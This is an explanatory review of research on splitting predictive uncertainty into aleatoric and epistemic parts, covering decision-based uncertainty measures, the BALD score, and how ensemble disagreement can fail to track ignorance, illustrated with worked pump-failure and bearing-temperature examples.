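*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al.) argues that machine-learning researchers should stop dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, because they use the two words for many more than two quantities. It proposes instead that the decision a forecast is meant to inform determines how to measure uncertainty, and that a plan for gathering data determines how much of it we should expect the data to remove.

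### Two words for many quantities

Suppose a forecaster puts equal weight on every failure rate from 0 to 1 and so gives a pump a 50% chance of failing. The forecaster's data will come from a test bench, where 10% of the pumps fail, but the forecasts will be judged at customers' sites, where 50% fail. Each quantity in the table matches one that Bickford Smith and colleagues found under the label beside it.

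| Quantity | Label | Value (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy within the plausible predictors | aleatoric | 0.500 |
| Entropy of a pump's outcome on the test bench | aleatoric | 0.325 |
| Entropy of a pump's outcome at customers' sites | aleatoric | 0.693 |
| Mutual information between outcome and predictor | epistemic | 0.193 |
| Fall in the forecast's entropy after unlimited bench data | epistemic | 0.368 |
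| Entropy of the weights on failure rates | epistemic | 0 |

The entropy in the last row is zero because the forecaster puts equal weight on every failure rate from 0 to 1. Entropy for a continuous quantity has no lower limit, so a value of zero does not mean that the forecaster knows the rate.

Confusing these quantities leads to wrong expectations. Kendall and Gal wrote that epistemic uncertainty increases for inputs unlike the training data, but aleatoric uncertainty does not. The outcomes may well be no more random there. But the average entropy within predictors is a property of the model, and it can rise or fall far from the data for reasons unrelated to that randomness.

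Even people who agree that epistemic uncertainty concerns the model define it differently. *Position* (2025), an essay on uncertainty in language-model agents, lists several schools of thought, including those that define it by how many models fit the data, by how much those models disagree, and by how far an input lies from the training examples. If a hundred plausible predictors all give 0.5, epistemic uncertainty is high by the first definition and zero by the second. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* argues that popular definitions directly contradict one another.

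### From a loss to a measure of uncertainty

The alternative begins with an action a, an unknown outcome z and a loss ℓ(a, z), which is the cost of having taken that action when that outcome occurs. A forecaster with beliefs p chooses the action with the lowest expected loss under p. Bickford Smith and colleagues, following work by Morris DeGroot in 1962 and Philip Dawid in 1998, take this lowest expected loss as the measure of uncertainty:

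h(p) = lowest value, over all actions a, of the average of ℓ(a, z) under p.

For a single guess under squared error, the best action is to give the mean, and h is the variance. For a full probability forecast under log loss, the best action is to report p, and h is the entropy. Anyone who knows what a forecast is for can therefore derive the right measure, without having to settle whether variance or entropy is right in general.

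The loss can also be in pounds. Suppose an owner can buy a spare pump for £40, which saves £100 if the pump in use fails. Let the loss be regret, meaning how much more the owner's choice costs than the better choice would have, given the outcome. Not buying has a regret of £60 if the pump fails, and buying has a regret of £40 if it survives. If the pump fails with probability p, the uncertainty is the smaller of the two expected regrets, 60p and 40(1 − p), which is £20 at p = 0.5.

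Suppose two equally credible predictors give 0.45 and 0.55. The owner should buy the spare whichever is right, because buying is better at any probability above 0.4. Learning which predictor is right would leave the expected regret at £20 on average, so the disagreement doesn't matter for this decision. If the spare cost £50, the owner should buy only above 0.5, and learning which predictor is right would reduce the expected regret from £25 to £22.50. Two owners with the same beliefs who face different prices can therefore have different amounts of uncertainty to remove, even though the mutual information is 0.005 nats for both.

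Uncertainty in this sense is still subjective, and Bickford Smith and colleagues keep it apart from how well the model predicts and from how much the real outcomes vary. They illustrate this with a Gaussian process fitted to two points, at x = −2 and x = 2, on an S-shaped curve that passes through zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The noise variance is 0.01. Working through their set-up for squared error gives these figures:

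| Input | Model's uncertainty | Actual expected squared error | Variance of real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| x = 8 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

The model is about equally uncertain at both inputs, but its mean forecast happens to be exactly right at x = 0, because of symmetry, and is wrong by 1 at x = 8. Nothing inside the model distinguishes the two cases, so Bickford Smith and colleagues insist on checking models against outside data before trusting them.

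### How much of it will go away

New data change the forecast, and the reduction in uncertainty is h before the data minus h after them. This reduction depends on which data arrive, so Bickford Smith and colleagues average it over the data that the real process would supply under a given plan, and call the result the expected uncertainty reduction. If the plan runs forever, the reduction is the reducible part of the uncertainty, and the rest is the irreducible part.

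In case B, the failure rate is either 0.9 or 0.1, and the owner can buy a spare for £40. Testing one pump of the same design would move the forecast to 0.82, where the expected regret is £7.20, or to 0.18, where it is £10.80. By the forecaster's own probabilities, one test would reduce the expected regret from £20 to £9 on average, so the owner should pay up to £11 for it. Unlimited tests would reduce it by £15, to £5. The actual average reduction depends on the true failure rate. One test removes £12.44 on average if the rate is 0.9, and £9.56 if it is 0.1. In case A, no number of tests would reduce the expected regret.

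The definition requires a loss, a learning method and a plan for gathering data, but not a set of plausible predictors, so it applies to a single neural network that outputs one prediction and is retrained on each new batch. The entropy split needs a distribution over parameters, and can be interpreted as a forecast of how much the learner will learn only if the learner updates by Bayes' rule.

Even with unlimited data, the data-collection plan matters if the model is misspecified in any way. It stops mattering if the model class contains the truth, the updating is exact and the plan samples densely from every kind of input. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore give the division into reducible and irreducible parts little practical weight. Nobody will have unlimited data, and an estimate of what the next ten or hundred labels would achieve is more useful to an analyst.

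Even that estimate requires approximations. The analyst doesn't know the process that will generate the data, so the model has to simulate it, and retraining a large network on every simulated batch takes too much computation. Simulation also gets less reliable the further ahead it runs. Several established quantities are special cases of the estimate. One is the "expected value of sample information", which Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer used in the 1960s to decide whether an experiment was worth its cost. Another is the BALD score, which treats the model's parameters as the unknown quantity and uses log loss.

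The account measures how much a learner's uncertainty will fall, which differs from how much the learner doesn't know. In case B, a forecaster who says 0.5 whatever the data has no reducible uncertainty, although two or three tests would tell anyone else a great deal. The reduction can also be negative. After a single failure, a forecaster who began with equal weight on every failure rate gives the next pump a 0.667 probability of failing. If the true rate is 0.5, learning from further data will make the forecaster less certain, raising the forecast's entropy from 0.637 to 0.693 nats.

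### What the BALD score estimates

Many researchers have read the BALD score, the mutual information between a label and the model's parameters, as the part of the uncertainty about the label that more data would eventually remove. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that, for a Bayesian model that would converge on a single set of parameters, the score is the forecaster's best estimate of this long-run reduction in uncertainty under a squared-error penalty. The forecaster supposes each plausible predictor in turn is the truth, calculates how far the entropy would fall, and takes a weighted average. The estimate is poor if the weights are poor, as they often are when there is little data.

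They tested this on tosses of a fair coin and on draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, both simple enough for exact calculation. In each setting they used 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations and averaged the errors over 50 repetitions. The score was often a coarse estimate of the long-run fall in entropy, though the estimate improved with more observations. It was a better estimate of how much information one more real observation would provide about the parameters.

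The pump example reproduces the pattern. The forecaster starts with equal weight on every failure rate, and the true rate is 0.5.

| Record so far | BALD score | True average information from one more pump | True long-run fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pumps | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 |
| 1 failure in 1 | 0.137 | 0.085 | −0.057 |
| 7 failures in 10 | 0.040 | 0.029 | −0.057 |
| 500 failures in 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0 |

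Before any tests, the score exactly matches what one pump will reveal, but it is entirely wrong about the long run. The forecaster expects a rate like 0.05 or 0.9, which would make outcomes easier to predict, but the rate turns out to be 0.5.

The split can also underestimate how much uncertainty is reducible. In Wimmer and colleagues' ensembles, most of the uncertainty it attributed to chance disappeared as the training data grew. Bickford Smith and colleagues cite that experiment and one of their own from 2024, and remark that BALD was less accurate than assuming all the entropy would disappear.

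If so, choosing labels by the entropy of the mean forecast should work better than choosing by BALD. Bickford Smith and colleagues compared the two rules using the set-ups of two earlier active-learning studies. Entropy tended to be the better estimator of the long-run gain, but BALD produced better predictions. Their explanation is that active learning acquires labels a few at a time, so the information one more label gives about the parameters is a more useful guide than the eventual fall in entropy, and BALD estimates that information fairly well. They don't claim that this holds in all settings, and they add that rules aimed at the predictions of interest rather than the parameters can do better still.

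A learner that chooses between inputs needs the right ranking, and a score can rank inputs correctly even when its values are wrong. Suppose ten pump designs each have a mean forecast of 0.5, and the BALD score is 0.2 for nine of them and zero for the tenth. For the nine, the outcome is fully learnable, so more data will eventually remove all 0.693 nats of uncertainty. The tenth behaves like a fair coin, so more data will remove none. Entropy is 0.693 for all ten. As an estimate of how much uncertainty data will remove, entropy has an average error of 0.07 nats, against 0.44 for BALD. But because entropy is the same for every design, the learner can't use it to avoid the tenth, as it could with BALD.

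BALD's success in choosing which inputs to label is therefore weak evidence that it measures epistemic uncertainty accurately. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) object more generally to judging epistemic scores by active learning and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, because the optimal strategies for those tasks differ from the commonly used scores.

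### Chance in one model, ignorance in another

An older objection is that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model. If a model of a coin toss describes only the coin, the result counts as chance, but if the model includes the speed, spin and height of the throw, the result follows from physical quantities that nobody measured. Young credits Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) with this argument. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) likewise places the boundary wherever the analyst chooses to stop adding detail to the model.

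Adding a feature to a model usually lowers aleatoric uncertainty and raises epistemic uncertainty. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates this with two classes that overlap when plotted against one feature. A second feature separates the classes, so aleatoric uncertainty falls, but it also creates regions where the model has no examples, so epistemic uncertainty rises.

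The same happens with pumps. Suppose 10 of 20 pumps have failed, and the forecaster starts with equal weight on every failure rate. The average entropy within predictors is 0.671 nats and the mutual information is 0.022. An inspector then finds that 10 of the pumps had worn seals. Nine of those had failed, as had one of the 10 with good seals. With a separate failure rate for each kind of seal, the average entropy drops to 0.412 nats. The mutual information rises to 0.038, because each rate is now estimated from 10 pumps instead of 20.

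Haußmann and colleagues separate two reasons for calling an uncertainty irreducible. One is practical, as with the worn seals before anyone thought to look at them. The other is that the physical theory contains chance, as quantum mechanics does in its standard interpretation. Both look the same in the formulas, so an analyst cannot tell which one applies by splitting the variance or entropy.

Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the question being asked as well as on the model. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (Sale, Bülte and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who releases a pendulum by hand from a slightly different angle each time. Someone who wants to know the starting angle of one particular swing is uncertain about a fixed quantity, and a better sensor would reduce that uncertainty. But someone forecasting releases in general treats the variation in angle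 as chance.

Alamri and colleagues take the argument furthest. They argue that an engineer who trains several networks and will deploy one at random should count the networks' disagreement as epistemic uncertainty about which one it will be. An engineer who will deploy their average has a single predictor, and the same number becomes part of that predictor's entropy. In case B, 0.368 of the 0.693 nats would be epistemic for the first engineer and none for the second. The algebra is right, but the conclusion confuses uncertainty about which predictor will be used with uncertainty about the true failure rate. Averaging the networks removes only the first, so the engineer still doesn't know whether the true rate is 0.9 or 0.1.

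Dependence on the model doesn't make the classification arbitrary. Once the forecaster has decided which facts about a pump count as the input, pumps with that description have a definite failure rate, which the forecaster either knows or doesn't. Even *Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue*, a forum post that mocks the idea of a noise floor built into the universe, defends "a genuinely useful decomposition" into what more training data could remove and a noise level to be modelled.

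### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot remove

Many authors define epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, reports that in machine learning the term usually means uncertainty about a model's parameters after training, which a larger training set would reduce. Young proves that this definition conflicts with the standard measure, mutual information.

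The proof uses a small example, retold here with pumps. All the training records come from pumps in fresh water, where each pump fails with probability 0.5. The forecaster must predict whether a pump in salt water will fail. Either salt water destroys the seals and every pump in it fails, or it doesn't and none do. The two possibilities are equally credible. Which one is true makes no difference in fresh water, so the two plausible predictors agree on 0.5 there, but they give 1 and 0 for salt water.

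Both predictors assign the same probability to every fresh-water record, so their weights stay at one half no matter how many records arrive. The mutual information for the salt-water pump therefore stays at 0.693 nats, which is the total uncertainty. A single test in salt water would remove all of it.

All the uncertainty is therefore epistemic under the measure, but none of it is under the definition, because more training data would not reduce it. If uncertainty can only be epistemic or aleatoric, the definition makes it aleatoric, even though a person who knew the hidden fact would have no uncertainty.

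The conflict doesn't depend on such extreme predictors. If the salt-water failure rate is either 0.9 or 0.1, the example becomes case B, with 0.368 nats that no fresh-water record can reduce. One salt-water test leaves 0.146 nats on average and two leave 0.083. The conflict also doesn't require salt-water pumps to be entirely missing from the records. If one record in a thousand comes from salt water, then by Young's bounds an average of at least 0.092 nats remains after 780 records.

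The obvious reply is that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some data. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) had observed that reducibility "depends heavily on what is defined as knowledge". Young accepts this reply but thinks it concedes the main point, because whether an uncertainty is reducible then depends on how data are acquired. That gives three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would remove. In *Position*, Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando also want a third category, for uncertainty about the domain in which a system operates.

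Young adds that people still use the narrow definition in practice, even if few would defend it. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source, and researchers validate a measure by showing that it falls as the training set grows. In the salt-water example, collecting more of the usual data wastes money, and the validation test would reject a measure that is exactly right. The criticism of the test is fair only for inputs that the training data don't cover. Where test cases resemble the training cases, as in most published checks of this kind, a correct measure should eventually fall, so one that doesn't is faulty.

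Data can even increase the epistemic term. Suppose a pump is equally likely to fail or survive, and a separate fair coin has landed out of sight. The coin has nothing to do with the pump, so the mutual information between them is zero. A device then reports whether the two "match", meaning heads with failure or tails with survival. The forecast for the pump is still 0.5, but anyone who saw the coin would now know the pump's fate. The mutual information has jumped to 0.693 nats, and an uncertainty that counted as chance now counts as ignorance. Young gives the general rule for a hidden fact J, a new observation Z and an outcome Y:

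fall in epistemic uncertainty = information Z gives about J − information Z gives about J once Y is known.

For the matching device, this difference is 0 − 0.693. The rule also shows a weakness of BALD, which maximises only the first term.

In a less contrived test, Young used Gaussian processes that behave identically within the range of the training data and differ outside it. Just beyond that range, the mutual information rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the number of training points grew from 2 to 32. The increase is tiny, but it appeared in all ten repetitions, and the usual definition implies a decrease.

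The loss-based account handles the salt-water example without a new category. The expected reduction is zero for a plan that tests pumps in fresh water and 0.693 nats for a plan that tests one in salt water. Because the definition includes the plan, anyone who uses it to call an uncertainty reducible has to say which plan would reduce it.

### The case for keeping the distinction

The most direct defence is *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty Is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning* (Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier, 2026). According to Alamri and colleagues' summary, it attributes the difficulties to limitations of current mathematical frameworks, not to the distinction itself. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about too many quantities. Temperature was a useful idea long before thermometers agreed, so having many imperfect measures doesn't show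 that there is nothing to measure.

The paper on dynamical systems, which shares two of these authors, argues on practical grounds that the two kinds of uncertainty call for different actions. A controller that steers a machine can learn about an unknown parameter by trying an action and watching the result, but it can't remove random disturbances by learning, so it has to leave a margin for them. Sale and colleagues consider the distinction essential for some tasks of this sort, while accepting that its usefulness varies with the task.

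Bickford Smith and colleagues could reply that the controller needs the expected uncertainty reduction from each available action, and that this number is enough to decide when to experiment. They would be right, but the calculation can be very demanding, and a designer can't begin it before fixing the loss and the list of actions. An engineer choosing sensors for a pump that many customers will use for different purposes is in that position. A general statement that the pump's failure rate in salt water is unknown is useful to all of those customers.

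The same paper shows that defenders do not need reducibility. Its introduction calls epistemic uncertainty reducible in principle, but it later describes systems in which some features of the state leave no trace in any available measurement, such as two pressures when the only gauge records their sum. Epistemic uncertainty about such features, according to the paper, "persists indefinitely". The paper calls it epistemic because the pressures have definite values that the observer doesn't know, whether or not any measurement could reveal them.

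### Disagreement as a definition without reducibility

Epistemic uncertainty can still be defined as variation among plausible predictors without requiring that it be reducible, and Young's example supports this. The two predictors give 1 and 0 for the salt-water pump, which correctly represents a forecaster who has no idea whether it will fail. Only the claim that more records would reduce the uncertainty is false. Young relies on the same understanding, and calls the uncertainty epistemic because someone who knew the hidden fact would have none.

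Uncertainty can also be reducible when all plausible predictors agree. Suppose everyone knows that pumps with worn seals fail at a rate of 0.9, that pumps with good seals fail at a rate of 0.1, and that half of all seals are worn. Every plausible predictor then assigns an uninspected pump a 0.5 probability of failure. Inspecting the seal would still remove 0.368 nats of uncertainty about failure on average. The owner lacks a fact about this pump, not knowledge about pumps in general. Disagreement and reducibility can therefore each occur without the other.

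Defining epistemic uncertainty by disagreement requires specifying a description of the input, because the disagreement is about the outcome probabilities given that description. The condition of the uninspected seal therefore counts as chance until the description includes it. The amount of disagreement also doesn't determine what to do. If predictors disagree strongly about a pump, the right response might be to collect more records of the usual kind, to test the pump in different conditions or, if the decision would be the same either way, to do nothing.

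Bickford Smith and colleagues are right that an analyst who needs such advice should calculate it from a loss and a plan for gathering data. But that calculation still depends on the plausible predictors, because the analyst has to simulate a test's results to estimate what it will achieve. In case B, a forecaster who kept only the averaged forecast of 0.5 would simulate a fair coin and value the test at nothing. The £11 figure depends on the forecast rising to 0.82 after a first failure, which happens only because one plausible predictor gives 0.9 and the other gives 0.1.

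## When disagreement fails to track ignorance

The forecaster in case B can value a test at £11 only because she has both plausible predictors. An analyst who works with neural networks rarely has every plausible predictor. The analyst has perhaps five or ten trained networks, and hopes that they differ in the same way as all the predictors that are plausible given the data. Researchers dispute how often they do. Trained networks can all make the same mistake, and they can also differ for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

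### Errors that every member shares

Johnson and colleagues showed that predictors can share a mistake, using an artificial problem with one input, x, and a yes-or-no label. The probability of "yes" rises and falls about once every 0.05 units near x = 0, but only about once every 0.7 units around x = 2. The training data contained 25,000 inputs, concentrated around zero, with two independent labels for each. An ensemble of eight networks and a Gaussian process classifier whose assumptions did not fit this pattern both had very low epistemic uncertainty near zero, where their forecasts were wrong.

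The data were sufficient to reveal the fast wave, with about 500 inputs in each cycle. A curve that smooths over the wave is off by about 0.21 on a typical input near zero, and the data rule out such a curve. The networks agreed because training led them all to miss the wave, so their agreement isn't evidence of which predictors remained plausible.

The networks in an ensemble can share an error even when the model class contains the truth. Training on a limited dataset requires regularisation, which stops a network from fitting every irregularity in the data but can also pull all the members' predictions in the same direction. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, call this pull "estimation bias" and consider it as much a part of epistemic uncertainty as disagreement is. The usual estimates leave it out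 because they measure only how much the members' predictions differ.

Error that disagreement misses often ends up in the estimate of noise. Suppose bearings run 3 degrees above the manufacturer's figure at a certain load, with a noise variance of 1, but every member of an ensemble predicts 1 degree above. The readings' average squared distance from that forecast is 1 + 2² = 5, so networks that learn a variance as well as a mean will learn a variance of 5. Because the members agree, the variance split attributes 5 to chance and 0 to ignorance, when the correct figures are 1 and 4. The total is correct, but an engineer who relies on the split will conclude that more tests are pointless, when they could correct the forecast.

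Jiménez and colleagues found this pattern on an artificial curve that is hard to learn but almost free of noise on the left, and simple but noisy on the right. On the left, a deep ensemble overestimated the noise and gave a low epistemic uncertainty, although its forecast was clearly wrong. With 100 training records, the forecasts deviated from the true curve by 0.147 on average. The square of that deviation, 0.022, was about three times the variance among the ensemble members, 0.007. With 500 records, the squared deviation was 0.010 and the variance was 0.004.

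A Bayesian can object that an exact posterior does allow for bias of this kind. Suppose a bearing's unknown temperature has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and one reading of it has a noise variance of 1. The best forecast is half the reading. Over repeated readings of the same bearing, that forecast has a variance of 0.25. Its bias is minus half the true temperature, so the squared bias averages 0.25 over the prior. The posterior variance is 0.5, the sum of the two.

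This objection is correct, but it depends on a sound prior. For a bearing whose true temperature is 3, the expected squared error is 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5, while the posterior variance is still 0.5. The objection also gives little reassurance about deep ensembles, because nothing in their training makes the members' spread match a posterior.

### Differences between training runs and between datasets

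Jiménez and colleagues have a second complaint, about the variation that the estimates do include. A trained network depends both on which records happened to be in the dataset and on random choices during training, such as the starting weights. The law of total variance separates these two influences on the forecast:

total variance = average variance between runs on one dataset + variance between datasets in the runs' average forecast.

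The members of a deep ensemble all train on the same data, so their disagreement covers only the variance between training runs. To measure the variance between datasets as well, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 fresh datasets from their artificial curve and trained ten networks on each. The table compares the total variance of those 200 networks, the reference, with the epistemic variance that several methods estimated from one dataset.

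| Method | 100 records | 500 records |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

The deep ensemble captured about a sixth of the reference variance with 100 records and about a third with 500. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the gap to the missing variation between datasets. This probably explains only part of the gap, since they also found that variation between runs was larger than variation between datasets at almost every input. The bootstrap ensemble resamples the records, which should recover some of the variation between datasets, but it came no closer to the reference variance.

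They write that every method's estimates fall systematically below the reference, but three of the averages in the table are above it at 100 records. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation also badly overestimated the noise in this test, so their high figures probably reflect a poor fit. But an estimate above the reference is not always a fault, because the reference leaves out bias. In the example with one temperature reading, the variance over repeated datasets is 0.25, while the correct posterior variance is 0.5.

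Jiménez and colleagues found similar results with real data. They divided 1.2 million records of New York taxi trips into 100 separate parts and trained five networks on each part to predict how long a trip would take. Variation between runs was again larger than variation between datasets for most inputs, and a deep ensemble's estimate was below the total for most trips.

### Spread that the training procedure determines

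An ensemble can miss the variation between datasets, and Young proves that its disagreement can also vanish during training while the forecaster's ignorance stays the same. The proof uses the salt-water example, where the failure rate is either 0.9 or 0.1 and we can't tell which from fresh-water records. The true mutual information for a salt-water pump is 0.368 nats, as in case B.

A network could be trained on many simulated versions of this problem, half with each failure rate. In each version, it receives the fresh-water records, forecasts the probability that one salt-water pump will fail, and is scored by log loss. A forecast of 0.5 gives the lowest average loss. If training succeeds, every member of an ensemble of such networks makes this forecast, whatever its starting weights, so their disagreement falls to zero.

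Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks. The true value stayed at 0.368 nats throughout training. The networks' disagreement was 0.231 nats early on and 0.00035 nats, about a thousandth of the true value, after 3,000 times as much training. The early figure was no more meaningful than the late one, because it came from the random starting weights.

The theorem rests on three assumptions. First, the class of networks must contain the correct averaged forecast, and that forecast alone must have the lowest expected loss. Second, training must lead every member of the ensemble to that forecast, whatever the random seed. Third, the measure of disagreement must be zero when the members are identical and change smoothly as they diverge, which is true of both variance and mutual information. These assumptions suit networks that learn from many simulated datasets, but not an ordinary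 deep ensemble, whose members train once on a single dataset that may contain no salt-water pumps.

The result is also consistent with defining epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among plausible predictors. The plausible predictors give 0.9 and 0.1, but the trained networks all give the marginal prediction, 0.5, which neither predictor gives. Young notes that members sampled faithfully from the posterior would give 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, and that their disagreement would correctly be about 0.368 nats. Training on the outcomes of two salt-water pumps at once would also preserve the information, because both fail with probability 0.41, rather than the 0.25 expected if each failed independently with probability 0.5.

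Young proves a different result for ensembles closer to ordinary practice, whose members are linear models with more weights than records, trained to fit noiseless data perfectly. Suppose a bearing's temperature is w₁ times the load plus w₂ times the salt level, and the only record is a temperature of 3 at a load of 1 in fresh water. Training sets w₁ to 3 in every member but leaves w₂ at its random starting value, because the salt level in the record is zero. At a load of 1 and a salt level of 2, each member predicts 3 + 2w₂.

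The members' variance at that point is therefore four times the variance of the starting weights. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the members' variance is 0.04, and if they have a standard deviation of 1, it is 4. Someone whose prior for w₂ has a standard deviation of 1 should report 4 in both cases. The ensemble's variance equals the correct variance multiplied by the square of the ratio of the starting scale to the prior scale, so it can be far too low or far too high.

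In a simulation with 60 weights, 20 records and ensembles of 256 members, the ensemble variance matched Young's formula with a typical error of 1.9%. It equalled the true epistemic variance only when the starting scale equalled the prior scale. Osband and colleagues' randomized priors work because the analyst sets that scale on purpose.

Weights can also vary without affecting any forecast. Young reports that Rügamer (2026) studies networks with more weights than they need, in which uncertainty about the weights remains even after the data have fully determined the function. If forecasts depend on two weights only through their product, and the data fix that product at 2, the pairs (1, 2) and (4, 0.5) give the same forecast for every input. More data will never distinguish these pairs, and there is nothing more to learn about the pumps.

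This is harmless for an analyst who compares forecasts, but it can mislead one who approximates the posterior over the weights. Suppose the approximation is centred on the pair (1, 2) and gives each weight an independent error with a small variance v. The variance of their product is then about (1² + 2²)v = 5v, even though the data determine the product. This false uncertainty comes from a careless approximation. Rügamer's result therefore concerns the opposite error to Young's, whose simulated problems have a real uncertainty that the outputs don't show.

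### Smaller disagreement in larger networks

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) reported that disagreement within ensembles of simple networks shrinks as the networks get larger. Kirsch (2025) reproduced the effect in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* and proposed an explanation that starts from the case where each member of an ensemble is itself an ensemble.

Suppose individual networks give a pump a failure probability of 0.9 or 0.1 equally often, depending on the random seed. The variance between them is 0.16. If an analyst averages the networks in groups of ten and compares the groups, the variance between group averages is a tenth of that, 0.016. With groups of a hundred, it is 0.0016. The disagreement between groups has almost disappeared, although the analyst has learned nothing about pumps. The networks within each group still disagree as much as before, but an analyst who looks only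 at the group averages can't see this.

Kirsch showed this with 24 image networks, trained on photographs of animals and vehicles and divided into groups. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, disagreement between them about unfamiliar photographs of house numbers collapsed, and it became a slightly worse signal for detecting those photographs. Random forests, which average many decision trees, showed the same collapse, so it is not specific to neural networks.

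The hypothesis is that a wide network acts as an implicit ensemble because it averages over many internal units. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits, varying only the networks' width. The table gives the ensembles' average mutual information on the digits, deliberately ambiguous digits, and pictures of clothing, which fit none of the categories.

| Width | Accuracy on digits | Digits | Ambiguous digits | Clothing |
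|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.97% | 0.040 | 0.183 | 0.228 |
| 4 | 98.59% | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.192 |
| 32 | 98.66% | 0.011 | 0.084 | 0.110 |
| 128 | 98.50% | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.110 |

Part of the fall in disagreement on ordinary digits could be real learning, since the wider networks were slightly more accurate. Disagreement about clothing fell by half, and learning is a much less convincing explanation for that, because no digit is the right answer and none of the networks trained on clothing.

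Widening the networks affected the ranking of images less than the size of the estimate. The probability that a random picture of clothing received a higher score than a random digit rose slightly with width, from 0.824 to 0.848. But Fellaji and Pennerath found that detection deteriorated significantly when similar networks were trained on photographs. Even where the ranking is preserved, a cutoff chosen for narrow networks will let through many more unfamiliar images when applied to wide networks.

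If wide networks contain an ensemble, it should be possible to extract it. Kirsch searched a single network of width 64 for ten sub-networks that each fitted the digits but used weights as different as possible. Their mutual information on clothing was 0.086, compared with 0.114 for ten separately trained networks of the same width and 0.192 for ten of width 4. The single network thus yielded much of the wide ensemble's disagreement, but less than half of the narrow ensemble's.

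Kirsch also took large pretrained image networks that average over the regions of an image before making a prediction, and removed the averaging so that the network made a separate prediction for each region. Disagreement between these predictions helped identify images the network was likely to get wrong in some cases but not others.

These experiments show that disagreement can shrink with width and that a single network can produce varied forecasts. They are weaker evidence that implicit ensembling causes the collapse, and Kirsch acknowledges that they do not prove it. The search for sub-networks rewarded diversity, so it might have found diverse sub-networks in any large network. Forecasts from different regions of an image can disagree simply because one region shows a dog and another shows grass.

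Kirsch also suggests a link to a theory of infinitely wide networks, in which training is said to lead to the same function from any starting point, but calls the connection speculative. Young's bearing example gives a reason for caution, because very wide networks in that theory behave much like linear models, whose starting weights continue to affect their forecasts away from the data. Ensemble members would become identical only if the effect of their starting weights were negligible.

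### Estimates that rise and fall together

Splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts is useful only if the two can vary separately. Jiménez and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and co-workers as evidence that the standard splits can produce highly correlated estimates of the two. If the correlation is nearly perfect, the epistemic estimate ranks inputs in almost the same order as the aleatoric one, so it adds little to the ranking.

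The formulas explain part of this. A network for a yes-or-no question computes a score and converts it to a probability p. If the members' scores have a small variance v, the variance of their probabilities is about v[p(1 − p)]², and dividing by 2p(1 − p) gives the mutual information:

mutual information ≈ v × p(1 − p)/2.

The aleatoric term of the variance split is about p(1 − p). If the variance v of the members' scores is the same for every pump, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates therefore rank the pumps identically. With v = 0.04, mutual information is 0.005 nats for a pump with a forecast of 0.5 and 0.0018 nats for one with a forecast of 0.9. The epistemic estimate can add information to the ranking only to the extent that v differs between pumps.

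A high correlation doesn't prove that the estimates are wrong, because the true quantities can also be correlated. In the bearing example with eight tests and a noise variance of 1, the exact variance between plausible lines was (1 + x²)/9 at load x. If the noise variance is 4, each test is less informative, and the variance between lines triples to (1 + x²)/3. Noisy inputs are also often the ones about which the data provide the least information. A benchmark therefore needs an independent measure of at least one of the two kinds of uncertainty, because the correlation between the estimates can't replace it.

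Jiménez and colleagues compared the ensemble's estimate of aleatoric noise with the true noise, which they knew for the artificial curve. They separated inputs with high and low noise, then divided each group by the size of the ensemble's bias. The estimate was far from the true noise where bias was high, so it varied with an error that more knowledge could have removed.

The true noise in the taxi trips is unknown. The reference is instead the estimate from networks trained on all 1.2 million records, which is compared with estimates from networks trained on 1% of them. This is a reasonable substitute if the full dataset removes nearly all of the bias. If networks trained on the full dataset still miss some pattern in the trips, the reference estimate includes that pattern as noise.

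### The case for deep ensembles

Despite these failures, deep ensembles often perform well in practice. Jain and Bates offer the most developed explanation from the frequentist side, which studies how estimates vary over repeated datasets. It rests on their theorem linking the bootstrap estimate to the Bayesian mutual information. In one illustration, they fitted a two-parameter classifier to 100 resampled datasets. The fitted curves looked very much like 100 draws from the exact posterior, and the two estimates of epistemic uncertainty agreed closely at every input.

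In their experiments, the larger part of the bootstrap estimate came from random seeds, and deep ensembles captured most of that part. Ensemble disagreement also ranked inputs in nearly the same order as that part did, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96 across the four tasks.

Jiménez and colleagues found much the same pattern. Jain and Bates think it explains why ensembles work, while Jiménez and colleagues see it as the reason their estimates are incomplete. They disagree about whether differences between training runs count as ignorance about the outcome.

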